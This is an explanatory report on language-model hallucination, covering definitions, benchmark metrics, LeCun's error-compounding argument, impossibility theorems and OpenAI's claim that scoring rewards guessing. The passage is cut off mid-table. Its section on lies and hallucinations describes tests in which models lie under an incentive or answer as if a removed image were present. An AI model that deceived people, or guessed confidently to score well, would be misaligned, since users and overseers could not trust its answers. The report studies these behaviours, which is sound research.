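# Hallucination, truth and context-tracking in language models: what was reported and what the evidence shows, 2025–2026

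## What hallucination means and how it is measured

A hallucination is content that a language model presents as fact but that the relevant reference, either the world or a supplied document, does not support. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluently whether or not they are right, so a reader usually cannot tell an invented court case from a real one by its tone. In 2025 news outlets reported that the newest models, which developers had trained to reason before answering, hallucinated more than the models they replaced. Whether they did depends heavily on what one counts as a hallucination and what one divides the count by, and published figures differ on both.

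### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that might come next in a text. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, where it predicts the next token across enormous quantities of text and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers according to how far off each prediction was. In a lay account, the French technology site Clubic points out that a model does not look up its answers in a hidden encyclopaedia. The training text also carries no labels marking statements as true or false.

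A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions well. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, each receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or from a checking program, and it can reward the final answer or the individual steps.

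A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the test report published with the GPT-5 models, this training teaches a model to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. The steps are generated text like any other, and Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, caution that a displayed chain of thought is not necessarily a transcript of the computation that produced the answer. Without web search, reasoning longer also gives a model no new facts, so when asked for a date of birth it can only use what it learned in training.

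### Factual errors, source errors and lost context

Suppose a user asks what year Marie Curie received her second Nobel Prize, and the model answers 1921. The correct year is 1911, so the answer is a factual error, which counts as a hallucination when output is judged against real-world facts.

Now suppose the user pastes in a two-line biographical note saying that Curie was born in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891, and asks for a summary. If the summary says she moved in 1895, it contains a source error, because the note does not support the statement. A summary that reads "Curie moved to Paris in 1891 and won two Nobel Prizes" also contains a source error. She did win two, but the note never mentions them, and a reader of the summary will think it did. This hardly matters with Curie, but it matters a good deal in a summary of a witness statement or a patient's record. If the note itself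 gave the wrong year, a summary repeating that year would be faithful to the source but false about the world.

Context loss is a failure to use or keep to something stated earlier in the same input or conversation. For example, a user planning a trip writes in her first message that she can travel only at weekends, and a dozen messages later the model proposes a train on Tuesday. The train may well exist and the answer may contain nothing false, which is a reason to separate context loss from the other two.

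Researchers have classified hallucinations in several ways. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers on summarisation then distinguished "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which the source neither confirms nor rules out. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the corresponding terms "closed domain", for material a model adds when told to use only a given text, and "open domain", for confident falsehoods about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "faithfulness" and "factuality" instead. A later survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), extends faithfulness to cover conflicts with the user's instructions and with the model's own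 earlier text, which include much of what this report calls context loss.

Liu and colleagues try to cover all of this with one definition. On their account, any test of hallucination requires three choices: a reference world that fixes what is true, a rule for which part of that world the model can see, and a policy for which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. Their opening example is a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, with a question about where he lives. If a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, its answer is true but contradicts the passage. Whether that counts as a hallucination depends on the policy, so a test that doesn't specify one has no determinate answer.

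This definition seems right, but it is narrower than it looks because claims labelled "unknown" do not count as hallucinations. A claim about Curie's prizes, which the note does not mention, would most naturally be labelled unknown. Yu and colleagues instead count a claim as a hallucination if it lacks support under the task's reference frame. By that standard, the claim about the prizes is a hallucination when the task is to stick to the document. Their rule suits summaries better, since unsupported additions are a large part of what readers of summaries want to know about.

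The line between hallucinations and ordinary mistakes is also blurry. In Clubic's example, a model reading a company's accounts hallucinates if it invents a revenue figure, but makes a calculation error if it takes the right figures and computes 20% growth instead of 10%. Most tests count both as wrong answers without distinguishing between them.

### Why a hallucination is not a lie

The same false sentence can be a hallucination or a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy, defines lying as making a statement that the speaker believes to be false, with the intention that the hearer accept it as true. A model that dates Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize to 1921 may have no better date available, so it can be wrong without being dishonest. The error would look more like a lie if the same model answered 1911 when asked neutrally, but 1921 when its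 instructions gave it a reason to prefer the later date.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) tests lying by giving the model an instruction that creates a motive, such as selling a product at any cost, and counting false answers to questions the model can otherwise answer. Yu and colleagues likewise require evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation before they call something deception. An answer that is false, false again when the question is repeated, or self-contradictory is not enough evidence.

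Whether language models have intentions is unsettled, so *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception by its function and does not require intent. Under its definition, deception is a misrepresentation that brings about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. OpenAI uses a looser definition, under which a model deceives when its answer misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took. One of OpenAI's tests removes the image from a question about an image and checks whether the model answers as though it were there. The system card describes such answers as both hallucinated and deceptive. If deception requires evidence of intent, they are hallucinations until someone shows that the model registered the missing image and hid the fact.

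### Counting right answers, wrong answers and silences

The simplest tests consist of short questions with known answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions built at OpenAI. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each response is graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged answer does not count as not attempted. For example, a response that names the right footballer and adds that another man may have scored as well, "but I am not totally sure", is graded incorrect.

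All the usual measures come from these three counts. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answered correctly, the error rate is the share it answered wrongly, and the abstention rate is the share for which it gave no specific answer. The conditional hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so abstentions score zero.

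OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) includes a small table of SimpleQA results for two of the company's reasoning models, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini. Both models date from 2025, so their results are useful for learning the measures but not for judging current systems. The first three rows below are OpenAI's, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Measure | Calculation | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
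|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | no answer ÷ all questions | 1% | 52% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + no answer) | 75 ÷ 76 ≈ 99% | 26 ÷ 78 ≈ 33% |
| Net score | % right − % wrong | 24 − 75 = −51 | 22 − 26 = −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini. Even that lead is uncertain, because the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 23.4% for o4-mini on the same test. On every measure that takes wrong answers into account, o4-mini does much worse. When it gave a definite answer, it was right about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

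A user who minds errors even slightly would prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini to the older o4-mini, despite its lower accuracy. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong answer subtracts L, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L. The two tie at L = 2/49, or about 0.04, so the newer model is better for anyone for whom a wrong answer does more than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the same pair of models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to argue that accuracy-based scoring rewards guessing.

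Publications use "hallucination rate" for different rows of this table. The *GPT-5 System Card* uses it for the error rate, which is 75% for o4-mini. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it for the conditional rate, which would be 99% for the same answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The benchmark also has a grade for partly correct answers, such as 25 when the question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the correct answer is 24.8. Partly correct answers are included in the denominator of the conditional rate but are not counted as wrong.

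Conditional rates are easy to misread. The 88% that The Decoder, a technology news site, reported for Google's Gemini 3 Pro is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, not among all its answers. For GPT-5 at its high setting, Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 39% and a conditional rate of 81%, so the model answered roughly half of all questions wrongly.

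The conditional rate can rise even when a model makes fewer errors. For example, a model might give 40 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 30 abstentions, while its successor gives 70 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 10 abstentions. The successor makes a third fewer errors, but its conditional rate is 67%, up from 50%. This happens because the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the answer, and doesn't account for how often it lacks the answer.

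The current edition of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports net score alongside accuracy and the conditional rate. A model that never answers anything gets a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have ranked fourth among 36 models at the benchmark's launch. The score also subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a right answer. That penalty is too small for questions about drug doses and probably too large for a pub quiz. Readers still need to look at all three counts, whichever single figure is reported.

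### Short answers, long answers and summaries

Rates from different kinds of test are not comparable, even when they have the same label. The *GPT-5 System Card* compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3, in three ways. In answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, with web browsing on, gpt-5-thinking's share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of answers with at least one major error was 78% lower. On SimpleQA without the web, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of questions wrong, compared with 46% for o3, a relative drop of about 13%.

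Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had their question writers keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI model responses to it was wrong, so the test is deliberately hard. Long answers lower the error rate, because the model chooses what to mention and can include many easy facts. On LongFact, a set of prompts asking for detailed accounts of things such as people and places, o3 with browsing got 5.1% of its claims wrong and GPT-5 0.8%, according to a news report that Human Progress reposted. o3's error rate on SimpleQA was 46%.

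The hallucination rate depends just as much on whether one counts claims or answers. If each answer contains thirty claims, and each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the error rate is 2% per claim, but about 45% of answers contain at least one error.

Examiners check summaries against the supplied document rather than against facts about the world, so a model can be marked down for adding something true but not for copying a false statement from the document. Yu and colleagues note that a claim with no source in the document is a failure in a summary, whereas a claim for which an open search finds no source remains undecided. There is no formula for converting one kind of rate into another. Wei and colleagues call it an open question whether models that do well on short factual answers also write accurate long ones.

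Nearly all these numbers come from an automated judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output. For short questions, the judge is given the response and a reference answer and picks a grade. Long answers have no reference answer, so grading them takes more steps. In one of the GPT-5 tests, o3 first listed every factual claim in a response, then, with access to a browser, marked the claims true, false or unsure in batches of ten.

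Judges grade short answers well. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge on two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of those answers wrong, but 15 of the 56 turned out to be right. That is a small share of the 1,000 answers, but more than a quarter of the apparent errors. Since the team also estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are defective, small differences between very accurate models on SimpleQA mean little.

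Longer text is harder to grade. OpenAI found that its judge and human checkers agreed on 75% of claims. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to have caught real errors that the humans missed. This is evidence in the judge's favor, but it also means that the human labels could not be treated as ground truth. The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded the same answers under several prompts. Its agreement with the reference labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.19 with one prompt and 0.65 with another, and its false positives fell from 117 to 31. When two publishers give their judges different instructions, a difference in their reported hallucination rates may be due as much to the judges as to the models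 being tested.

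## The view that false statements are built into language models

On this view, hallucination follows from the way language models work, so better data and training may make it rarer but cannot end it. Amr Awadallah is the chief executive of Vectara, which builds AI tools for businesses and tracks how often chatbots invent information when they summarise news articles. He told the New York Times in May 2025, "Despite our best efforts, they will always hallucinate. That will never go away." The article, which was about rising error rates and is quoted at length in IEEE ComSoc's *Sources*, attributed this to chatbots guessing the best response from probabilities instead of following a strict set of rules.

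Taken literally, the claim that language models "always hallucinate" is modest, because it would hold even for a model that made one false statement in a billion, and few users would mind errors that rare. Some arguments for this view would show only that errors never reach zero, while others, if sound, would show that errors stay common.

### A missing model of the world

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, blames their errors on the lack of a reliable model of the world. He argues that they have learned how words go together without a dependable representation of the people, things and events the words refer to. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, gives a similar explanation. He defines a world model as something that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows.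 In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that developers can train a model on common questions, but that there is always a long tail of other questions for which "you get nonsense."

In a 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. He has not softened his view since. In April 2026 he described the industry's bet on scaling as "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026). French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that at the RAISE Summit later that year he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor data. These remarks concern intelligence in general more than false statements. LeCun also has a stake in the matter, since his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models.

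Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on the diagnosis in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The researchers attribute this error to training text that links short distances with walking so often that the association outweighs the purpose of the trip. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, with web search and other tools switched off, Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. In a second test, models had to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that ruled one of them out. They often chose wrongly, even though they answered the relevant factual questions correctly when asked separately.

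Marcus and LeCun would expect this sort of failure, since the models had the facts but did not combine them. But the team designed the questions to elicit errors, so the results don't show how often models err in ordinary use. The worst of the four language models also made ten times as many mistakes as the best, so any shortcoming they share does not determine how often they go wrong.

### Errors that compound with length

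LeCun's best-known argument is that the longer a language model's answer is, the more likely it is to be wrong. The model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and nothing later can repair them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

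If e is 0.001, or one fatal error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is error-free with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. The probability falls to 5% at 3,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 at 10,000 tokens. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) concluded from the formula that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a thread reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepts that training can reduce e. If e is 0.0001, a 1,000-token answer is error-free 90% of the time, but a long enough answer is still almost certain to contain a fatal error.

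LeCun showed the formula again at New York University in September 2025, on a slide that included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists that assumption and two others, that e is the same at every position and that a model cannot recover from an error. He writes that the algebra is fine and that the open question is whether the assumptions describe real systems.

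The assumptions that errors are independent and that e is constant both look doubtful. In the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", a model is very unlikely to get "was" or "in" wrong, and nearly all the risk of error is in the name of the city. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly argues that reliability depends on a small number of decisive tokens. If an answer of any length depends on twenty such tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, it will be correct 82% of the time. Clustered errors also spoil fewer answers than the formula implies. If the same average of one wrong token per thousand comes in bursts of ten, about 90% of thousand-token answers contain no errors.

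Dependence between errors can also make matters worse, because a model that has written something false then builds on it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this with a simple equation, not fitted to data, in which every earlier error raises the chance of another, so the failure rate climbs with each step. So the fact that errors are not independent does not by itself refute LeCun's argument.

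The assumption that a model cannot recover from errors matters more. A forum reply, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, points out that a model reasoning in text can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. Suppose a model has a 0.001 chance of going off track at each token and, once off track, a 0.01 chance of recovering at each token. As the answer gets longer, the probability of being on track levels off at 0.01 ÷ 0.011, or about 91%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats compounding more formally, but it relies on the disputed assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

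Reasoning models solve hard problems after writing many thousands of tokens. If a model could not recover from mistakes, it would have to make fewer than one fatal error per 14,000 tokens to succeed even half the time at 10,000 tokens. Either models are already that accurate or they do recover, and in either case the formula gives little reason to expect failure at ordinary lengths.

However, a model needs some sign of an error to recover from it. It can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back, but an invented date of birth may not conflict with anything else in a biography. LeCun's arithmetic is roughly right for a list of unrelated facts, if applied to claims instead of tokens, but the same is true for any author who works from memory. The blogger jyesawtellrickson observes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that an imperfect world model also drifts from reality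 as it predicts further ahead.

### The computability theorem

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, offer a proof that does not depend on error rates or on how a model generates text. They treat a language model as a computable function, a program that takes any string of characters and always finishes by returning a string. A second function, the ground truth, assigns each string its single correct answer. The model trains on questions paired with correct answers. It hallucinates, in their sense, if at every stage of training it gets at least one question wrong.

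The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of all the models, in which each stage of a model's training is a separate entry. All possible questions are also numbered, and a table shows every model's answer to every question. The ground truth is then chosen to contradict each answer on the table's diagonal, which holds the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second, and so on. In this small example, the correct answer is always the diagonal entry plus one.

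| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 7 | **5** |
| Correct answer, by construction | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on. Every model is wrong on at least one question, whatever its size or training data. A second construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. In it, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all models up to that number. The correct answer to question 2, for example, differs from the answers of models 0, 1 and 2, so each model is wrong on every question from its own number onwards.

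These constructions need a list of models that a program can generate. Such a list exists for all models that run within a given time limit, but not for all computable functions. For the general result, Xu and colleagues apply the construction to one model at a time. They conclude that for every computable model there is a computable ground truth on which the model errs infinitely often. They add that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by reasoning step by step, because a model that checks its own work is still computable.

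The theorem establishes that for each model there is *some* set of correct answers on which it fails, and the proof constructs that set by choosing answers that contradict the models' outputs. It does not follow that a model must fail on the questions people actually ask. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but this does not justify that conclusion. They do give examples of real tasks that models cannot do, such as listing every string of length n made from two letters. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so at n = 50 the list has more than a quadrillion entries, and no person could write it out either.

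The limits of computation cannot explain why a model gives the wrong date for Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, because a lookup table with one entry would get it right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not account for errors on problems that a model can compute. They also say that it does not apply to models with access to outside knowledge, such as a search engine or a database, because these models get information about the correct answers from sources other than training examples.

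### Infinitely many errors, almost never met

A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still make errors very rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model fails on every question after the twentieth, users get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, formalize this observation as a theorem. They accept the negative result and strengthen it by showing that a single ground truth can make every model hallucinate. They also prove that, for any ground truth and any distribution of user questions, a suitable training method can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. This requires training questions drawn from the same distribution, training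 answers that are all acceptable, and enough training data.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof relies on a program they call the Rote Memorizer, which stores the training questions with their answers and returns an empty string for anything else. With enough data, its training set includes nearly every question that is short enough to be common. The amount of data needed is enormous, since there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters even in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. They also show that no method does much better in the worst case without stronger assumptions about language. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect low error rates from any model that someone could build. It does show that the diagonal argument cannot explain high error rates, and that these come from the data or the algorithm.

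Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues against the requirement that future questions resemble past ones. He also rejects the diagonal proof, partly because real inputs have a maximum length and so are finite in number. But he still thinks errors are inevitable, on the older argument that no amount of past experience guarantees that a generalisation will hold for new cases. That is true of people as well as models. It supports the claim that errors will never reach zero, but it doesn't show whether they will be common.

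### What abstention changes

Xu and colleagues note that a model that declines every question never hallucinates, but they argue that a useful model must eventually answer something outside its training data, and that its answer will then be wrong under some ground truth. For users, it matters more how many questions a model would have to leave unanswered to avoid errors.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, works this out for yes-or-no questions about whether a formal theory proves a given statement. The theory is consistent and rich enough to express arithmetic. It proves some statements and refutes others, meaning that it proves their negation. If a program always finished, answered "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and could abstain on the rest, its "yes" answers would give a computable way to separate the provable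 statements from the refutable ones. Logicians have long known that no such way exists. So a program that always finishes and makes no errors must abstain on some questions that have a definite answer.

This result replaces an impossibility with a trade-off between errors and coverage. Imamura states that it gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate. The result does weaken the strong reading of Awadallah's "always", because a system can avoid false answers if its users let it decline to answer often enough. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, largely because it abstained far more often. The theorems discussed here give no minimum error rate for such a model, unlike the statistical lower bound of Kalai and Vempala, which belongs to the view that models are trained to guess.

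### What would count against the view

No observation could refute the claim that a language model will at some point state a falsehood. LeCun's formula can be tested, because it predicts that the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as answers get longer. If models can recover from errors, the curve should flatten. Miranda proposes to compare the two predictions on systems that work with a verifier, such as the type-checker of the proof language Lean, but his post of May 2026 reports no results. A flattening curve there would show that a model with a checker recovers, which LeCun could accept. A better test would leave out the checker and keep each step equally hard, for example by having a model track a running total over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 additions.

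Any test of this view needs a definition of a language model agreed in advance. In 2024 LeCun listed reasoning, mathematics and the use of search engines among the things language models do badly. By 2026 he was describing systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best as "no longer pure LLMs", so their successes need not count against his view.

The claim about a missing world model would be hard to defend if models without tools made almost no mistakes on newly written questions like the one about the car wash. A model without search would be evidence against the claim that false statements will stay common if it made fewer errors than a careful specialist working from memory on a fresh, broad sample of users' questions. It would have to answer most of them, since a model can always make fewer errors by answering fewer questions.

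## The view that models are trained to guess

On this view, language models state falsehoods because their training and tests reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argued this in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which OpenAI announced in September 2025 in a blog post of the same title. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in April 2026, for which Kalai and colleagues added an experiment and changed the title to mention how tests are scored.

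In one example, the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn. The team explains why pretraining produces a model that makes up such dates and why later training doesn't stop it.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Pretrained models seldom misspell words, but they do invent birthdays. OpenAI illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given enough labelled photographs. But no program can learn to predict a new pet's birthday from photographs labelled with birthdays, because nothing in the picture reveals the date.

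The team makes this precise by comparing writing with classifying. Sort all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. Then set a test, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test by labelling a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of the test that it misclassifies, then:

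err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes any error it labels as valid with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. When the model labels valid statements as errors, it gives each of them a low probability. If its total probability for low-probability statements matches their share of the training text, most of that total has to fall on errors, because there are too few valid statements to account for it.

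The term δ measures how far this match fails, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the 1/|E| line and the share of the training text that those statements make up. The team calls a model with a small δ calibrated, referring to the probabilities it gives to texts and not the confidence it expresses in words. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the line up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have done this already.

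The bound is therefore informative only when δ is small and there are many more wrong answers than right ones. Birthdays fit well because each person has 364 wrong dates. For a true-or-false question, the |V|/|E| term makes the bound uninformative, and the team proves a separate theorem for multiple choice. They also assume that the training text contains no errors. Errors in the text would probably raise the model's error rate, so the result is stronger for holding without them.

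### Facts that appear only once

In 2023, Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibrated models must make up some "arbitrary" facts, those whose truth cannot be determined from the training data. The proof does not depend on the model's architecture or on bad data. The 2025 preprint extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

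The expected number of errors depends on the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once. Suppose a training set contains ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two other people. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the rate is 20%, even though half of the people appear only once.

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often the next statement will concern someone new, by a method that Alan Turing devised. The method works because, if one removes a statement from the pile at random, its subject is missing from the rest exactly when it was a singleton.

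If the training set is enormous, the rate stays at 20%, and users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern someone who isn't in the training text. If the model spreads its guesses evenly over the calendar, it gets 364 out of 365 of these questions wrong, for an overall error rate of 19.9%. On the Is-It-Valid test, it rejects these people's true birthdays, which make up 20% of the valid half, or 10% of the whole test. With δ at zero, the formula gives 2 × 10% − 2/364, or about 19.5%, just under the actual error rate.

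If the model instead says "I don't know" about anyone it has not seen, it makes no errors. But "I don't know" then appears far more often in its answers than in the training text, so δ rises to about 20% and the lower bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore allows such a model, and shows only that pretraining alone should not be expected to produce one.

For a finite training set of N statements, the team subtracts a further (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for sampling error. With 100 million birthday statements and a singleton rate of 20%, there is a 99% probability that a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 18% of questions. With 10,000 statements, the correction is about 90 percentage points, which exceeds the 20% singleton rate, so the bound gives no information. The team also describes an efficient method that yields a calibrated model with an error rate close to the singleton rate, so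 the bound could not be raised much.

The weakest assumption is that users' questions have the same distribution as the training text. The team admits this is unrealistic and suggests that error rates may be even higher when the assumption fails. They could also be lower, for instance if people mostly ask about celebrities. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 version also has no notion of truth separate from the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia.

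The singleton rate also fails to explain invented references, a well-known kind of hallucination that models have often produced. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists, so few should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues concede this and suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database. They also attribute miscounted letters to a poor model. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered 2 or 3, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Rare facts also don't easily explain the errors that Hu and colleagues collected, in which models knew the relevant facts but still chose the wrong scientist. So the birthday theorem covers one important source of error. Others fall under the more general bound, which can't be calculated until someone measures the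 misclassification rate.

### Why a guess never loses

Vempala said in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that developers might try to remove the problem during pretraining by penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction, but that this could have other undesirable consequences. In practice, developers try to reduce false statements after pretraining. The team's second claim is that the tests developers use to compare models work against this effort.

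Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses at random on 10,000 birthdays it doesn't know will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and will outscore a model that declines every time. Guessing has a higher expected score than declining on any question, whatever the model knows, because at least one possible answer has some chance of earning the point. This is also true for models with web search, since a guess can still earn the point when the search finds nothing.

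Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* takes the same view. It compares models to a pupil who knows nothing about the cotton gin but writes an essay on it anyway, in case it happens to be right, which most pupils would be too embarrassed to do. The post also says that pretraining leaves wrong guesses unpunished, which is less accurate. In pretraining, any probability a model puts on a wrong token is taken from the right one, which worsens its score. The model therefore does best when the probability it gives each token matches how likely that token is. Right-or-wrong marking, by contrast, makes any guess score at least as well as no answer.

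To see how common such marking is, the team reviewed ten influential benchmarks as they stood in mid-2025. These included Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from dozens of fields, and SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing software. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" can score below a partly invented answer.

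Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, but a model could get a perfect calibration score by giving only wrong answers and claiming 0% confidence in each. The review concentrates on headline leaderboards, though, and Kalai and colleagues mention that one of the same collections also includes a bias test on which "unknown" is often the correct answer.

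### Charging for wrong answers

The team proposes to add an instruction to each test question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model maximises its score by following the instruction. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the choice depends on t as follows.

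| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

(The preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams use them. The team adds that each question should state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this scoring because separate hallucination tests have little influence by comparison. When the penalty is stated, one model can do best under every penalty by adjusting how often it declines to answer. Otherwise, a model that declines often and one that rarely does will each score higher under some penalties, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

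For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models, using factual questions from SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know". The table shows the results under ordinary instructions, before and after adding this check. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point. The team ran the test in February 2026 on models released in 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

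| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
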